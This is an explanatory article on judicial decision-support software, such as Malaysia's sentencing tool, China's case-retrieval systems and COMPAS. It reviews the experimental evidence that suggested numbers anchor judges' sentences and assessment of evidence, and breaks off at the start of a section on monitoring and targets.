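# Anchoring by judicial decision-support algorithms: how suggested outcomes affect judges' assessment of evidence

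## Software that suggests outcomes to judges

Judicial decision-support software gives a judge information or advice about a case but leaves the decision to the judge. Courts have used simple versions since at least the 1990s, mostly to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend or miss a court date. Newer programs suggest an outcome, such as a bail condition, a range of sentences, or the text of a judgment. A *suggested outcome* is a decision or range of decisions that software proposes to a judge for a particular case.

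Malaysia's courts first used such a program in February 2020, in Kota Kinabalu, the capital of the state of Sabah. According to The Sun's *Sabah court uses AI to sentence drug offenders*, a 26-year-old man pleaded guilty before Magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun to possessing 0.16 grams of methamphetamine, an offence that carries up to five years in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 ringgit, or both. Defence counsel asked for a good-behaviour bond, while the prosecution asked for prison, arguing that the offence was rampant in Sabah. The magistrate entered the weight of the drug and the man's previous convictions, occupation, marital status and age into a form on the court's computers. A screen in the courtroom showed nine months' imprisonment, with an estimated probability of 52.56%. Given a chance to respond to the figure, both sides stood by their earlier submissions, and the magistrate imposed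 nine months.

Counsel had objected that the software "might affect the court's thinking in sentencing", according to Gempak's *Malaysian judiciary makes history using artificial intelligence sentence two cases*. The magistrate answered that it would help the court, since it drew on a database of cases from Sabah and neighbouring Sarawak between 2014 and 2019. Nothing in the hearing shows who was right, because we can't tell whether the magistrate would have chosen nine months without seeing the software's suggestion.

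In Kota Kinabalu the number came only after the defendant had admitted the facts and both lawyers had spoken. In a contested case, a judge might instead open the file and find a proposed sentence ahead of the witness statements. The judge could still reject the proposal, but might read the statements to see whether anything in them rules it out rather than to find out what happened. How likely this is may depend a good deal on how much the software proposes.

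### From risk scores to draft judgments

The tools that suggest least give judges only a *risk score*, a prediction such as the chance of rearrest before trial, with no instruction about what to do with it. Judges who set bail in parts of the United States receive one from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine facts about the defendant's age, record and current case. It assigns each fact a whole number of points and adds them up. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, explains that the designers based the point values on a statistical analysis of 750,000 cases, and reports that more than 40 counties use the tool, though that count is now several years old. Albright describes COMPAS, a commercial competitor with hundreds of inputs, as a black-box machine-learning model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on criminal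 risk assessment, doubt that it is so sophisticated, because attempts to reconstruct it point to something close to ordinary linear regression. They could identify only one real machine-learning tool in use in this field, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe what judges consider that a score leaves out. The software's prediction, f(X), depends only on recorded facts X, such as age and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U is what only the judge can observe, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and ε is noise, such as fatigue or a defendant's irrelevant mannerisms. The decision is a separate step, because a judge may also care about deterrence or retribution, which are not predictions about the defendant.

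Even when the software shows only a score, somebody has to decide whether a probability of, say, 35% is labelled "moderate" or "high". A low cut-off puts more people who would not offend in the "high" group, while a high one misses more of those who go on to offend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of cut-off as a question of values that more data will not settle.

A *recommendation* states a suggested outcome as advice, such as "release without money bail" (money bail being a sum that a defendant must post to leave jail before trial). Kentucky shows how small the step from prediction to advice can be. Judges there could already see whether the software rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, as Albright recounts, a new policy advised them not to set money bail for defendants in the low and moderate groups. The calculation of risk did not change. Policymakers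 could have advised leniency for the low group alone, and the same predictions would then have led to different advice. A recommendation therefore combines a forecast with somebody's view of how much risk is acceptable, and a judge who follows it adopts both. (The Kentucky policy also obliged judges to consider the score, which complicates any attempt to measure the effect of the advice by itself.)

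Malaysia's sentencing software is a current example of a tool that shows judges a recommended sentence rather than a score. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Malaysia* (2026) lists the main inputs as age, nationality, occupation, marital status, criminal record and, in drug cases, the quantity. The program then recommends a range based on past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak. In July 2021 the judiciary announced that it would extend the system in phases to the lower criminal courts of Peninsular Malaysia. None of the listed inputs concerns the strength of the evidence. That makes sense because the tool is used after conviction, but it limits what we can learn from the tool about how judges assess evidence.

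Similar-case retrieval software suggests outcomes less directly, by showing how courts decided earlier cases that it treats as comparable. China has built the largest such system, the Same Type Case Reference system, which dates from 2015. A Chinese judge uploads a complaint or a hearing record and receives a set of comparable cases, according to *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States that is unconnected with the JudgeGPT software in Pakistan. The system can also calculate an expected sentence or summarise the usual remedies. A judge who learns that 40 of 50 comparable thefts ended in a fine has received a suggestion, even if the software doesn't explicitly recommend a fine.

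The quality of that suggestion depends on which cases the database holds. China's public website of judgments has more than 160 million documents, but Ferrari and colleagues point out that there is no full account of the missing ones. *La transformation numérique de la justice* (2025), a French study, warns that when language models learn from published judgments, thin first-instance rulings may outweigh the rare leading decision that ought to govern, simply because there are more of them.

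With a *deviation alert*, the judge drafts a decision first. The software then compares it with the result it predicts for similar cases and shows a warning if the two differ. In FaXin, a system that China's Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024, the warning also prompts a supervisor's review.

Draft judgments propose the most because they give reasons as well as a result. Judges of the Rio de Janeiro State Court can ask a program called ASSIS to draft a decision from the case file and existing case law. Heavy caseloads make such a tool attractive. Ferrari and colleagues report that the average Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or about 8.6 final rulings every working day.

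Los Angeles began testing a comparable tool, Learned Hand, in February 2026. Six judges and their research attorneys use it mainly to research the law, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings, according to CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026). The court told CalMatters that it runs the tests on motions that judges have already decided, although the contract also permits live cases. One of the county's judges, who spoke anonymously, feared that courts would take a draft as a reference point and "get stuck to that initial analysis". The district attorney, Nathan Hochman, has the same concern. KFI AM 640's *L.A. County Courts Test AI Tool to Help Judges Write Rulings* (2026) quotes him comparing the software with a law clerk who offers a tentative position before the judge has formed one. The company's founder, Shlomo Klapper, replies that judges need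 not trust the tool, because they can trace each point to its source. Checking sources should catch an invented citation, but Hochman's concern would remain even if every citation in the draft were accurate.

Albright places all such systems on a spectrum with four settings. Judges have no algorithmic information in the first, see a prediction in the second, and see both a prediction and a recommendation in the third. In the fourth, an algorithmic rule fixes the outcome, leaving judges no discretion. Researchers who conclude that algorithms outperform judges have usually compared the first setting with the fourth. Those who study judges at work have compared the first with the second or third, often without separating those two. Albright instead isolates the effect of adding a recommendation to a prediction.

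The spectrum describes bail tools better than newer ones. Case retrieval, alerts and drafts all fall somewhere in the middle, because they leave the decision with the judge. But an alert that reaches a supervisor is much closer to a binding rule than advice that a judge can ignore without telling anyone.

### What assessing evidence requires

In a hypothetical assault trial, a neighbour testifies that, from across the street at night, she saw the defendant strike the victim. The defendant's brother swears that the two of them were at home. Phone records place the defendant's phone somewhere in the district.

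To assess credibility, the judge has to decide whether each witness is telling the truth and whether an honest witness might be mistaken, which is the more likely problem with the neighbour. The judge also decides how much weight to give each item in light of the others. The phone records prove little alone, but they are hard to reconcile with the brother's story. The judge must then decide whether all the evidence together meets the standard of proof. In common-law countries, a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claim generally succeeds if it is more likely true than not.

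In much of continental Europe, and in legal systems that follow its model, judges follow a principle called the free evaluation of evidence. Older European law gave some kinds of proof a fixed value, so that two eyewitnesses or a confession could settle a case. Under free evaluation, the judge decides what each piece of evidence is worth and gives written reasons, which should explain why the court believed one witness over another. The losing side can then see why it lost, and an appeal court can check the reasoning.

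*Independent assessment* means that judges weigh the evidence themselves and then decide the outcome on that basis. A judge who starts with an outcome can still write reasons that mention every witness, and a reader of the judgment might not notice that the outcome came first.

Judges tend to want to assess evidence themselves. *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, by Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, reports on focus groups held in 2025 with 12 judges in the United Kingdom, five of them justices of the Supreme Court. The judges thought AI could help set out the facts on appeal, a task one of them called "extremely tedious", because a lower court has already found those facts. They would not let AI find facts at first instance, because that can require deciding who is lying. A county court judge placed this work "very much on the human side of the boundary". Eleven of the twelve sat in the High Court or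 above, and the study recorded their opinions of AI without testing how they behave when given a draft.

One participant, a British judge, said that writing the hard part of a judgment is how a judge thinks the result through. If so, a judge who edits a finished draft has skipped part of the assessment. By contrast, the New York court system's advisers on AI concluded that a judge may delegate drafting but not judgment, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) reports. That advice works only if drafting and judgment can be separated. They probably can be for a routine scheduling order, but the British judge's objection seems hard to answer for a ruling on which of two witnesses to believe.

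Even without software, judges do not always live up to this duty. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites findings that a simple decision tree can accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions from a few cues. Bail hearings also often last only minutes, so a suggested outcome may not be displacing a long and careful weighing of evidence.

### Finding facts, predicting behaviour, choosing a sanction

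Software might influence at least three tasks that judges perform. At trial, a judge finds facts about the past. At a bail hearing, the judge mainly predicts whether the defendant will return to court and avoid committing new offences. At sentencing, the judge chooses a sanction, often after a guilty plea has settled what happened, as in Kota Kinabalu.

Most of the research concerns bail and sentencing because, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, researchers can check whether a released defendant came back to court but have no comparable record of whether a judge was right to believe a witness. Their review covers pretrial release, sentencing and parole, and the large majority of its studies come from the United States.

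Findings about bail decisions may not apply to trials. A risk score may be the best available information on the question a bail judge must answer, so moving toward it could be sensible. But a proposed sentence based on age, criminal record and the weight of a drug gives no information about whose bag the drug was in, so it would be an error for a judge to read testimony on that point differently because of it. Some software does help with fact-finding, such as Shanghai's "206" system, which helps judges authenticate evidence in criminal cases, but such tools are a small part of what researchers have measured.

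### Anchoring, overrides and agreement

Five terms recur in the debate.

| Term | Meaning | In a courtroom |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The pull of a judgment toward a value that a person has seen beforehand, even when the value carries no information | One judge sees "nine months" and settles on ten; another, with the same file and "three months" on the screen, settles on five |
| Automation bias | Following a machine's output despite available information that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it | The software shows no earlier convictions, and the judge never turns to the page that records two |
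| Override | A judge's decision to depart from the suggested outcome | The screen reads "release without money bail", and the judge sets bail at $5,000 |
| Agreement rate | The share of decisions that match the suggestion, whether or not the suggestion caused the match | Eighty of 100 sentences fall within the software's range, and 75 might have done so without it |
| Displacement | The replacement of independent assessment by checking, adjusting or justifying a suggested outcome | The judge reads the witness statements only for passages that support the draft |

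Courts have good reasons to let judges override the software's suggestions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* mentions errors in the data and unusual facts that make a general rule unreliable. Three Malaysian cases that the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes show that whether a judge followed or overrode a suggestion does not reliably show whether it influenced the judge.

In *Denis v Public Prosecutor* (2020), the software suggested ten months for possession of 0.01 grams of methamphetamine, and the magistrate imposed twelve to deter others. Although this overrode the suggestion, twelve months is close to ten under a statute that allows up to five years, and a magistrate who had started from ten and adjusted upward would have reached a similar sentence. (The High Court later reduced the sentence without explanation.) In *Public Prosecutor v Adrian Kheung Peng Yin* (2021),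 the software proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit for causing hurt, and the court set 1,800, which looks more like a real departure from the suggestion.

In *Sukerdi bin Damit*, which reached the High Court in Sandakan in 2025, the sentence was exactly the recommended ten months. The defendant argued that it was excessive, but the High Court upheld it, finding that the magistrate had applied the right sentencing principles and considered everything relevant. The magistrate may have done so, but one who had simply adopted the figure and then supplied the principles could have produced the same record. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know what the same judge, or a similar one, would have done without the suggestion.

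### Four views

Some argue that judges who see a suggested outcome before weighing the evidence anchor on it, which pulls their assessment of the evidence toward it. Others argue that judges conform because courts monitor their departures from the software and hold them to performance targets, such as cases closed, time taken or reversals on appeal. Sceptics of both accounts maintain that judges still decide for themselves, citing frequent overrides and the modest effects measured so far. Still others accept that the software influences judges and welcome it, because they expect judges to make better decisions with a program that applies recorded information consistently than they would alone.

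## The view that a suggested outcome anchors the judge

This view starts from evidence that judges and lawyers anchor even on numbers they know to be irrelevant. Proponents argue that if a journalist's question or a roll of the dice can lengthen a prison sentence, a program that draws on thousands of past cases should influence judges at least as much, since they have some reason to trust it. Proponents therefore expect judges who see "nine months" on a screen to move toward that sentence, whether or not the case warrants it.

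Since a judge who overrides a suggestion may still have moved toward it, the frequent overrides that sceptics cite are compatible with strong anchoring.

Dozens of experiments show that seeing a number shifts the judgments of lawyers and laypeople toward it, but there is much less research on whether the shift is larger when the number comes from an official program.

### Numbers from a wheel, a journalist and a pair of dice

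The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic demonstration of anchoring in 1974. Participants spun a wheel of fortune, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who got 10 and 45% among those who got 65. These figures appear in *Confronting Cognitive "Anchoring Effect" and "Blind Spot" Biases In Federal Sentencing* (Bennett, 2014), an article by a US federal judge who had by then sentenced more than 4,000 defendants.

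Anchoring also affected estate agents valuing a house in an experiment that Bennett describes. They had less reason to grasp at any number than people asked about the membership of the United Nations, which few know much about. The agents, in Tucson, Arizona, toured the property and received a ten-page packet of information about it. The packets differed only in the listing price. Agents who saw a price of $119,900 appraised the house at $114,204 on average, while those who saw $149,900 appraised it at $128,754. Only about one agent in ten named the listing price among the three things that had mattered most.

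The best-known experiments on sentencing come from Germany. In an early one, judges read the file of a rape case along with a sentencing demand from a computer science student who played the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered one of 12 months (Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, *Anchoring effect*).

In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, the same psychologists (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reported four experiments with numbers even less relevant to sentencing. In the first, 42 judges and prosecutors considered a rape case and imagined a phone call from a journalist. The journalist asked half of them whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, and asked the other half the same question about three years. They were told not to answer. According to Bennett, those asked about one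 year imposed an average of 25.43 months, and those asked about three years imposed 33.38.

A journalist might conceivably know something about sentencing, so in the second experiment the researchers clearly told participants that the suggested number was random. Englich (2006) describes the procedure in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of this research. Thirty-nine practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years' experience, read the relevant passages of the penal code and the case of a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation. After marking the demand as too low, too high or just right, they chose a sentence. Those who had seen nine months chose longer sentences than those who had seen three.

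In the third experiment the participants produced the random number themselves. They threw a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a total of three or nine, and wrote the result on their own questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. The average sentence was about five months after a three and about eight months after a nine. When Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked afterwards, 79% said that the demand had been irrelevant to their decision. These 52 participants were junior lawyers with some first experience in criminal courts. Retellings of the experiment often turn them into judges, but the practising judges took part in the version with the written statement. (The fourth experiment looked at how anchoring works, and its result depends on a theory explained below.)

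Irrelevant numbers influence American judges too. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which judges decided how much to award the victim of a serious injury. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for failing to reach the $75,000 minimum for federal court. The motion had no merit because the injuries were so severe, but judges who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1,249,000 among those who did not. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie found similar problems in studies of more than 600 trial judges in three countries. These judges also gave shorter sentences when they had to answer in months rather than years.

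Experience seems to raise judges' confidence more than their resistance to anchoring. In a later German experiment, specialists in criminal law felt surer of their sentences than non-specialists, but the prosecutor's demand influenced both groups about equally. Englich reports that participants' certainty was unrelated to how far the demand had moved them. If this holds for software, a judge's sincere assurance that the program had no influence is weak evidence that it had none.

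Most of the German experiments could have exaggerated the effect by asking participants to say whether the anchor was too high or too low before choosing a sentence. Imhoff and Nickolaus (2021), in *Combined Anchoring*, point out that no judge has to do this in court, and that in a 2005 experiment the effect disappeared when participants skipped the comparison. Software may bring this comparison into court. In Kota Kinabalu, the magistrate invited both sides to respond to the program's suggested sentence of nine months, so everyone in the room had to consider whether it was right. A deviation alert likewise prompts a judge to compare two numbers.

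### How strong the pull is

A single German experiment with about 20 people in each group could easily overstate the effect. In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues combined 29 studies on damages and sentences, with 2,177 legal professionals (including 244 law students) and 6,372 laypeople. They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary.

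The size of the effect depends on what researchers compare. The effect size (d) was 0.58 in studies that compared people who saw an anchor with people who saw none, and 0.91 in studies that compared a high anchor with a low one. The second figure is larger because the two anchors pull judgments in opposite directions. The first comparison is closer to the choice a court faces when deciding whether to introduce software.

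Both figures are probably too high. Journals prefer striking results, so small studies that find no effect often go unpublished. Bystranowski and colleagues estimated how many such studies were missing and corrected for them, which reduced the two effects to 0.40 and 0.62. They warn that the available methods for detecting this bias perform poorly when the studies differ a lot, as these do. If sentences for a certain kind of theft had a standard deviation of three months, an effect of 0.40 would mean a difference of a little over one month.

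Legal professionals anchored somewhat less than laypeople. In studies with a no-anchor group, the effect size (d) was 0.49 for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople. In comparisons of high and low anchors, it was 0.84 for professionals and 0.94 for laypeople. Neither difference was statistically significant. Legal training may offer some protection, but the studies do not establish this, and professionals clearly anchor. Bystranowski and colleagues also found significant anchoring when participants had to choose within a fixed range, so statutory limits do not remove the effect.

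Anchoring has also replicated better than many famous findings in psychology. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite a large 2014 replication project in which anchoring effects were two to three times larger than in the original studies. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes from many fields, puts the overall effect at 0.825 on a scale similar to Cohen's d and finds that it remains large after correction for extensive publication bias.

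Some of the more surprising claims about anchoring have weak support. Englich's review cites evidence that numbers can anchor people even when they flash by too quickly to notice. That evidence came from a paper called *Subliminal anchoring*, and two large, preregistered attempts to repeat it found no effect. (In a preregistered study, researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before collecting data.) *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* similarly reports weak or absent effects for incidental numbers, which people happen to see but don't compare with anything. A sentence displayed on a courtroom screen is hardly incidental, so these findings do little to weaken the argument that software can anchor judges. They do make it less plausible that any number in a case file will shift the result.

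### Measuring the pull on a judge

Cohen's d allows researchers to compare experiments, but it does not say how far the anchor moved people relative to where it might have moved them. The *anchoring index* does. It divides the difference between two groups' answers by the difference between the anchors they saw:

anchoring index = (average answer after high anchor − average answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

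In the dice experiment, the sentences were about eight months with an anchor of nine and about five months with an anchor of three, so the index is (8 − 5) / (9 − 3), or 0.5. A value of 0 would mean that the anchors made no difference, and a value of 1 would mean that the answers moved as far as the anchors did. The same calculation gives the following results for the experiments above.

| Source of the number | Low and high anchor | Difference in answers | Anchoring index |
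|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel of fortune | 10 and 65 (per cent) | 20 points | 0.36 |
| Listing price of a house | $119,900 and $149,900 | $14,550 | 0.49 |
| Student playing the prosecutor | 12 and 34 months | almost 8 months | about 0.36 |
| Journalist's question | 12 and 36 months | 7.95 months | 0.33 |
| Loaded dice | 3 and 9 months | about 3 months | about 0.5 |

In these experiments, people's answers moved by a third to a half of the distance between the anchors. The figures for court cases come from small groups, so the differences among them may well be due to chance.

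Because the anchoring index compares groups, it cannot show how far a particular judge moved. For that, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which requires the same person to give an answer before and after seeing the suggestion:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a judge reads a file and writes down six months. The software then suggests nine, and the judge settles on eight. The weight of advice is (8 − 6) / (9 − 6), or about 0.67, meaning the judge moved two-thirds of the way to the software's figure. A judge who stays at six scores 0, and one who adopts nine scores 1. If the software had also suggested six, the weight would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

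Court records seldom contain the sentence a judge had in mind before seeing the software's suggestion, so the weight of advice usually cannot be calculated from them. In *Denis*, the Malaysian drug case, the software suggested ten months and the magistrate imposed twelve. The weight of advice would be (12 − 15) / (10 − 15), or 0.6, if the magistrate first had fifteen months in mind, but 0 if the magistrate had twelve in mind all along.

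In an experiment, researchers can ask judges for an initial figure before showing them the software's suggestion. But a judge who has already written down six months may follow the suggestion less closely than one who sees it with no number in mind. The weight of advice might then understate how much the software influences judges who see its suggestion first.

### Several numbers at once

Judges in real cases usually hear a demand from each side, and those demands might cancel or outweigh the software's influence. Imhoff and Nickolaus studied this with 475 German law students. The students read a file on a man who visited his partner unannounced, saw her kissing another man in a bar, and killed him with a blow from a bottle. The file included police and medical reports, witness statements and the defendant's criminal record. All parties agreed that this was manslaughter and that the defendant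 was responsible, so the students had only to choose a prison sentence.

Each student saw one of three pairs of prosecution and defence demands: 105 and 75 months, 153 and 75 months, or 153 and 27 months. Some students read the prosecution's demand first and others the defence's. Nobody had to say whether a demand was too high or too low. Both sides' demands influenced the sentences, and the order made no difference.

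Some students seem to have followed the prosecution's demand and others the defence's. If they had all averaged the two, their sentences would have clustered in the middle, and the results fitted that pattern less well. A defendant's sentence could therefore still depend on which demand the judge followed, even if the two demands cancel out on average across many judges.

Earlier work had suggested that order matters a great deal. Englich reports that in a shoplifting case, the prosecutor's demand had no anchoring effect when the defence's demand of one month came first. The later experiment is larger and preregistered, so its result is more convincing. If that result is right, a court gains little by showing the software's figure after the lawyers have spoken, as the court in Kota Kinabalu did.

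Lawyers may also pass an anchor on to the judge. In another German experiment, participants playing the defence saw a prosecutor's demand of either 12 or 34 months and then made their own recommendation. Those who saw 34 months recommended longer sentences for their own client. None said they had tried to accommodate the prosecutor, and some said their strategy was to ask for the lowest sentence possible. The researchers then gave each recommendation, together with the original demand, to another participant playing the judge. According to Englich, the prosecutor's demand influenced the final sentence mostly through the defence's recommendation. A software figure that both lawyers see before they speak could influence the judge in the same way, even if the judge ignored the software.

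Englich describes a further experiment on whether judges respond to the merits of a case or only to the numbers. Experienced judges first rated arguments for the defence in a shoplifting case. The researchers then gave new participants either the three strongest or the three weakest of these arguments, along with a high or low demand from the prosecution. The sentences varied with the demand but not with the quality of the arguments. When asked, participants could still tell which arguments were strong. They had apparently assessed the arguments correctly but not used that assessment, though an experiment of this size could have missed a modest effect.

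### How a number might change a decision

Psychologists agree more on whether anchoring exists than on what causes it. The disagreement matters here because on some accounts the anchor changes what a judge thinks of the evidence, while on others it changes only the number the judge writes down.

The oldest explanation is *insufficient adjustment*. The judge starts from the suggested nine months and, if that seems too high, lowers it step by step, stopping at the first acceptable figure. Suppose a judge would accept anything between four and seven months. That judge would come down to seven from a suggestion of nine but go up only to four from a suggestion of three, even though the file and the judge's opinion of it are the same in both cases.

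The adjustment explanation works best for anchors that a judge finds unacceptable. Englich notes that someone who already finds the anchor plausible has no reason to adjust. This limits how well the explanation applies to courtroom software, because a program that learns from past sentences will mostly suggest plausible ones. Adjustment might explain what happens when a judge overrides the program, but another explanation would be needed for a judge who sees an ordinary figure and never thinks of a different one.

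Insufficient adjustment also implies that people in a hurry should anchor more, because they have less time to move away from the starting point. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was either double or half the true length. Estimates after high anchors were on average 1,567 kilometres longer than after low ones. Some participants had two minutes and others had as long as they liked, but the time limit did not significantly increase anchoring. The other three studies found no effect of time either.

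The river study was an imperfect test because participants with the time limit took about half as long as the others but did not report feeling more hurried. Still, its results count against the worry that judges with heavy caseloads will anchor more simply because they have less time for each case. Overworked judges may still accept a suggestion for reasons other than anchoring, such as saving effort.

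The German researchers prefer an explanation called *selective accessibility*. In their account, the judge first considers whether nine months could be the right sentence, and tests the idea by looking for facts that would fit it, such as a long criminal record or the use of force. Those facts are then easier to recall than the ones that favour leniency, so the judge chooses a sentence closer to nine months. If this is what happens, the suggestion affects how the judge sees the evidence without the judge noticing.

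The fourth experiment in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* tested for this process. Legal professionals again threw loaded dice to get a sentencing demand and compared it with the sentence they thought right. Before choosing a sentence, they sorted words into incriminating and exculpatory arguments as fast as they could. Participants who had thrown a high demand recognised incriminating words much faster than those who had thrown a low one. The high number had apparently made the case against the shoplifter easier to think about.

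Reaction times are indirect evidence, however, because a person may recognise an incriminating word quickly without giving the fact behind it more weight. The wider theory, selective accessibility, is also in doubt. The courtroom experiment adapted a method from research on car prices, in which people who had considered a high price were quicker to recognise the names of expensive makes. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory of anchoring*, repeatedly failed to reproduce a central finding from that line of work, published in *The use of category and exemplar knowledge in the solution of anchoring tasks*. Röseler and colleagues call the theory falsified.

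Some evidence points the other way. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reasoned that an anchor should have no effect if it brings to mind only what a person would have thought of anyway. Their experiments supported this. Bystranowski and colleagues, writing after the failed replications, thought the evidence did not clearly favour selective accessibility or its main rival, and each might explain part of the effect.

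A rival account, *scale distortion*, holds that an anchor changes what the numbers mean to a judge but not what the judge believes about the case. A judge might consider a theft moderately serious whatever sentence the software suggests, but translate "moderately serious" into eight months after seeing a suggestion of nine, and into five after seeing a suggestion of three. Rachlinski and colleagues found that judges gave shorter sentences in months than in years, which seems to fit this account, since changing the unit adds no new fact about the crime.

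Civil cases offer a more direct way to separate the two accounts, because researchers can ask people about the facts as well as the money. In a 1996 experiment, students read about an injury claim in which the plaintiff asked for a smaller or larger sum. According to Englich, larger demands raised both the award and the participants' estimate of the probability that the defendant had caused the injury. The second effect is worrying because the size of a claim is not evidence of who caused the harm. But Bystranowski and colleagues cite the same work as finding that larger demands did not change how severe people thought the harm was.

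A court might respond differently depending on which account is right. If anchors distort only the scale, better information about typical sentence lengths could help, and accurate software might supply it. If anchors change which facts come to mind, a judge who sees a suggestion early may read the rest of the file differently, and an accurate range of past sentences would not prevent that.

### From dice to software

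The experiments with judges described so far used numbers from lawyers, journalists and dice. To apply them to courtroom software, critics also claim that judges will give extra weight to an official program. There is little support for this claim in the anchoring research, though it is a reasonable guess. Bystranowski and colleagues sorted anchors by their relevance to the decision. In studies with a no-anchor group, d was 0.52 for irrelevant numbers, 0.57 for numbers from the parties, and 0.59 for informative numbers such as awards in similar cases. These differences are not statistically significant. Authority may add little to the anchoring effect, although even irrelevant numbers have an effect large enough to matter.

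In the United States, the closest thing to a suggested sentence with official backing is the range recommended by the federal sentencing guidelines, a table of 258 cells that predates machine learning. A federal probation officer calculates the range for each defendant. It was binding until 2005, when the Supreme Court made it advisory. Many judges disliked the guidelines and thought the sentences too long. Yet Bennett observes that, for the most part, the length of sentences hardly changed once judges were free to depart from the guidelines. In 2011, judges sentenced 1.9% of defendants above the range, and 18.6% below it without the government's backing.

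Bennett blames anchoring, because the guideline range appears early in the report that judges read before sentencing. He proposes that judges note a tentative sentence before they see the range. He has experience of sentencing, but his figures cannot separate anchoring from other reasons for staying close to the range. Judges may agree with it, or they may want to treat similar defendants alike, which was the purpose of the guidelines. They must also still calculate the range, so a judge who considers it is partly following the law.

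To isolate the software's influence, researchers need to change its output while keeping the case the same. Two online experiments did this with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. In the first, 225 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read short profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. One group saw only the profiles, another also saw the COMPAS scores, and a third saw the scores with a warning about possible racial disparities. People without the scores were right 54.2% of the time and people with them 51.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants would have been more accurate had they copied COMPAS, which was right 65.0% of the time.

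Despite this result, the second experiment suggests that participants did not ignore the score. The researchers lowered each defendant's COMPAS score by three points for one group of participants and raised it by three for another, within the limits of the ten-point scale. Participants' own risk ratings of the same defendants averaged 3.88 in the group that saw the lowered scores and 5.96 in the group that saw the raised ones, a difference of 2.08. Since the two versions of a score were never more than six points apart, the anchoring index is at least 2.08 / 6, or 0.35. The researchers calculated the index separately for each defendant and got an average of 0.57.

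The experiment shows that people will follow a score that somebody has tampered with. This is serious because a faulty program could mislead the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes. But the experiment is weaker evidence of anchoring in the strict sense. Someone who throws dice knows that the result carries no information about the crime, whereas these participants thought they were seeing a prediction from a real risk tool, and it was sensible to give it some weight. They also had no legal training and only a few lines about each defendant, so they had little else to rely on. The software also gave them a risk score rather than a suggested outcome.

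Evidence from working courts is harder to interpret. Shanghai's "206" system also recommends outcomes by comparing a new case with past verdicts. Wu and Lin explain in *When Algorithms Meet Justice* that a prosecutor enters case details and the system considers more than 50 variables, from the suspect's employment history to whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. It can suggest whether to detain the suspect and predict the likely sentence. Prosecutors may show that prediction to a defendant while negotiating a guilty plea. They then recommend a sentence to the judge.

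Wu and Lin used data from Shanghai's prosecution service and found that cases with AI assistance took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentencing recommendations that prosecutors made with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those made without it. The software's involvement could have made judges more compliant, which would explain the gap of about ten percentage points, but there are at least two other possible explanations.

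One is case selection. If prosecutors used the system mainly for routine thefts and handled unusual cases without it, the AI-supported recommendations would have been easier to accept from the start. Routine cases also take less time, so selection could also explain part of the 23%.

The other possibility is that the software improved the recommendations, at least in the sense of bringing them closer to what judges normally do. A judge might privately settle on ten months and accept any recommendation within a month of that. The judge would refuse a prosecutor who, working alone, asked for thirteen months, but would agree if the software led the prosecutor to ask for ten and a half. The acceptance rate would rise even though the judge's assessment of the case had not changed. A program trained on past verdicts should be good at producing such recommendations.

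Wu and Lin report anchoring, but in prosecutors rather than judges. In their fieldwork, prosecutors who saw the system's recommendation first found it very hard to depart from, even when the facts of the case might have justified a different sentence. They sometimes gave the recommendation more authority than it deserved. This supports the idea that software can anchor trained lawyers in their daily work, although the evidence comes from field observation rather than a controlled comparison.

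The software could therefore influence a judge in Shanghai who never looks at it, by changing the sentence the prosecutor demands. In the German experiments, the prosecutor's demand affected the judge's sentence, but so did the defence's, which gave defendants some counterweight. Wu and Lin report that defence lawyers in Shanghai have no access to the "206" system and often do not know that the prosecutor has used it.

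## The view that targets and monitoring push judges to conform

A judge can impose the sentence the software suggests without changing their view of the evidence. Suppose a judge reads a file, decides on six months and drafts the judgment. The software predicts nine months for such cases and shows a deviation alert. To keep six months, the judge has to write an explanation, wait for a senior colleague to read it and perhaps defend it at a meeting, whereas changing the draft to nine takes a minute.

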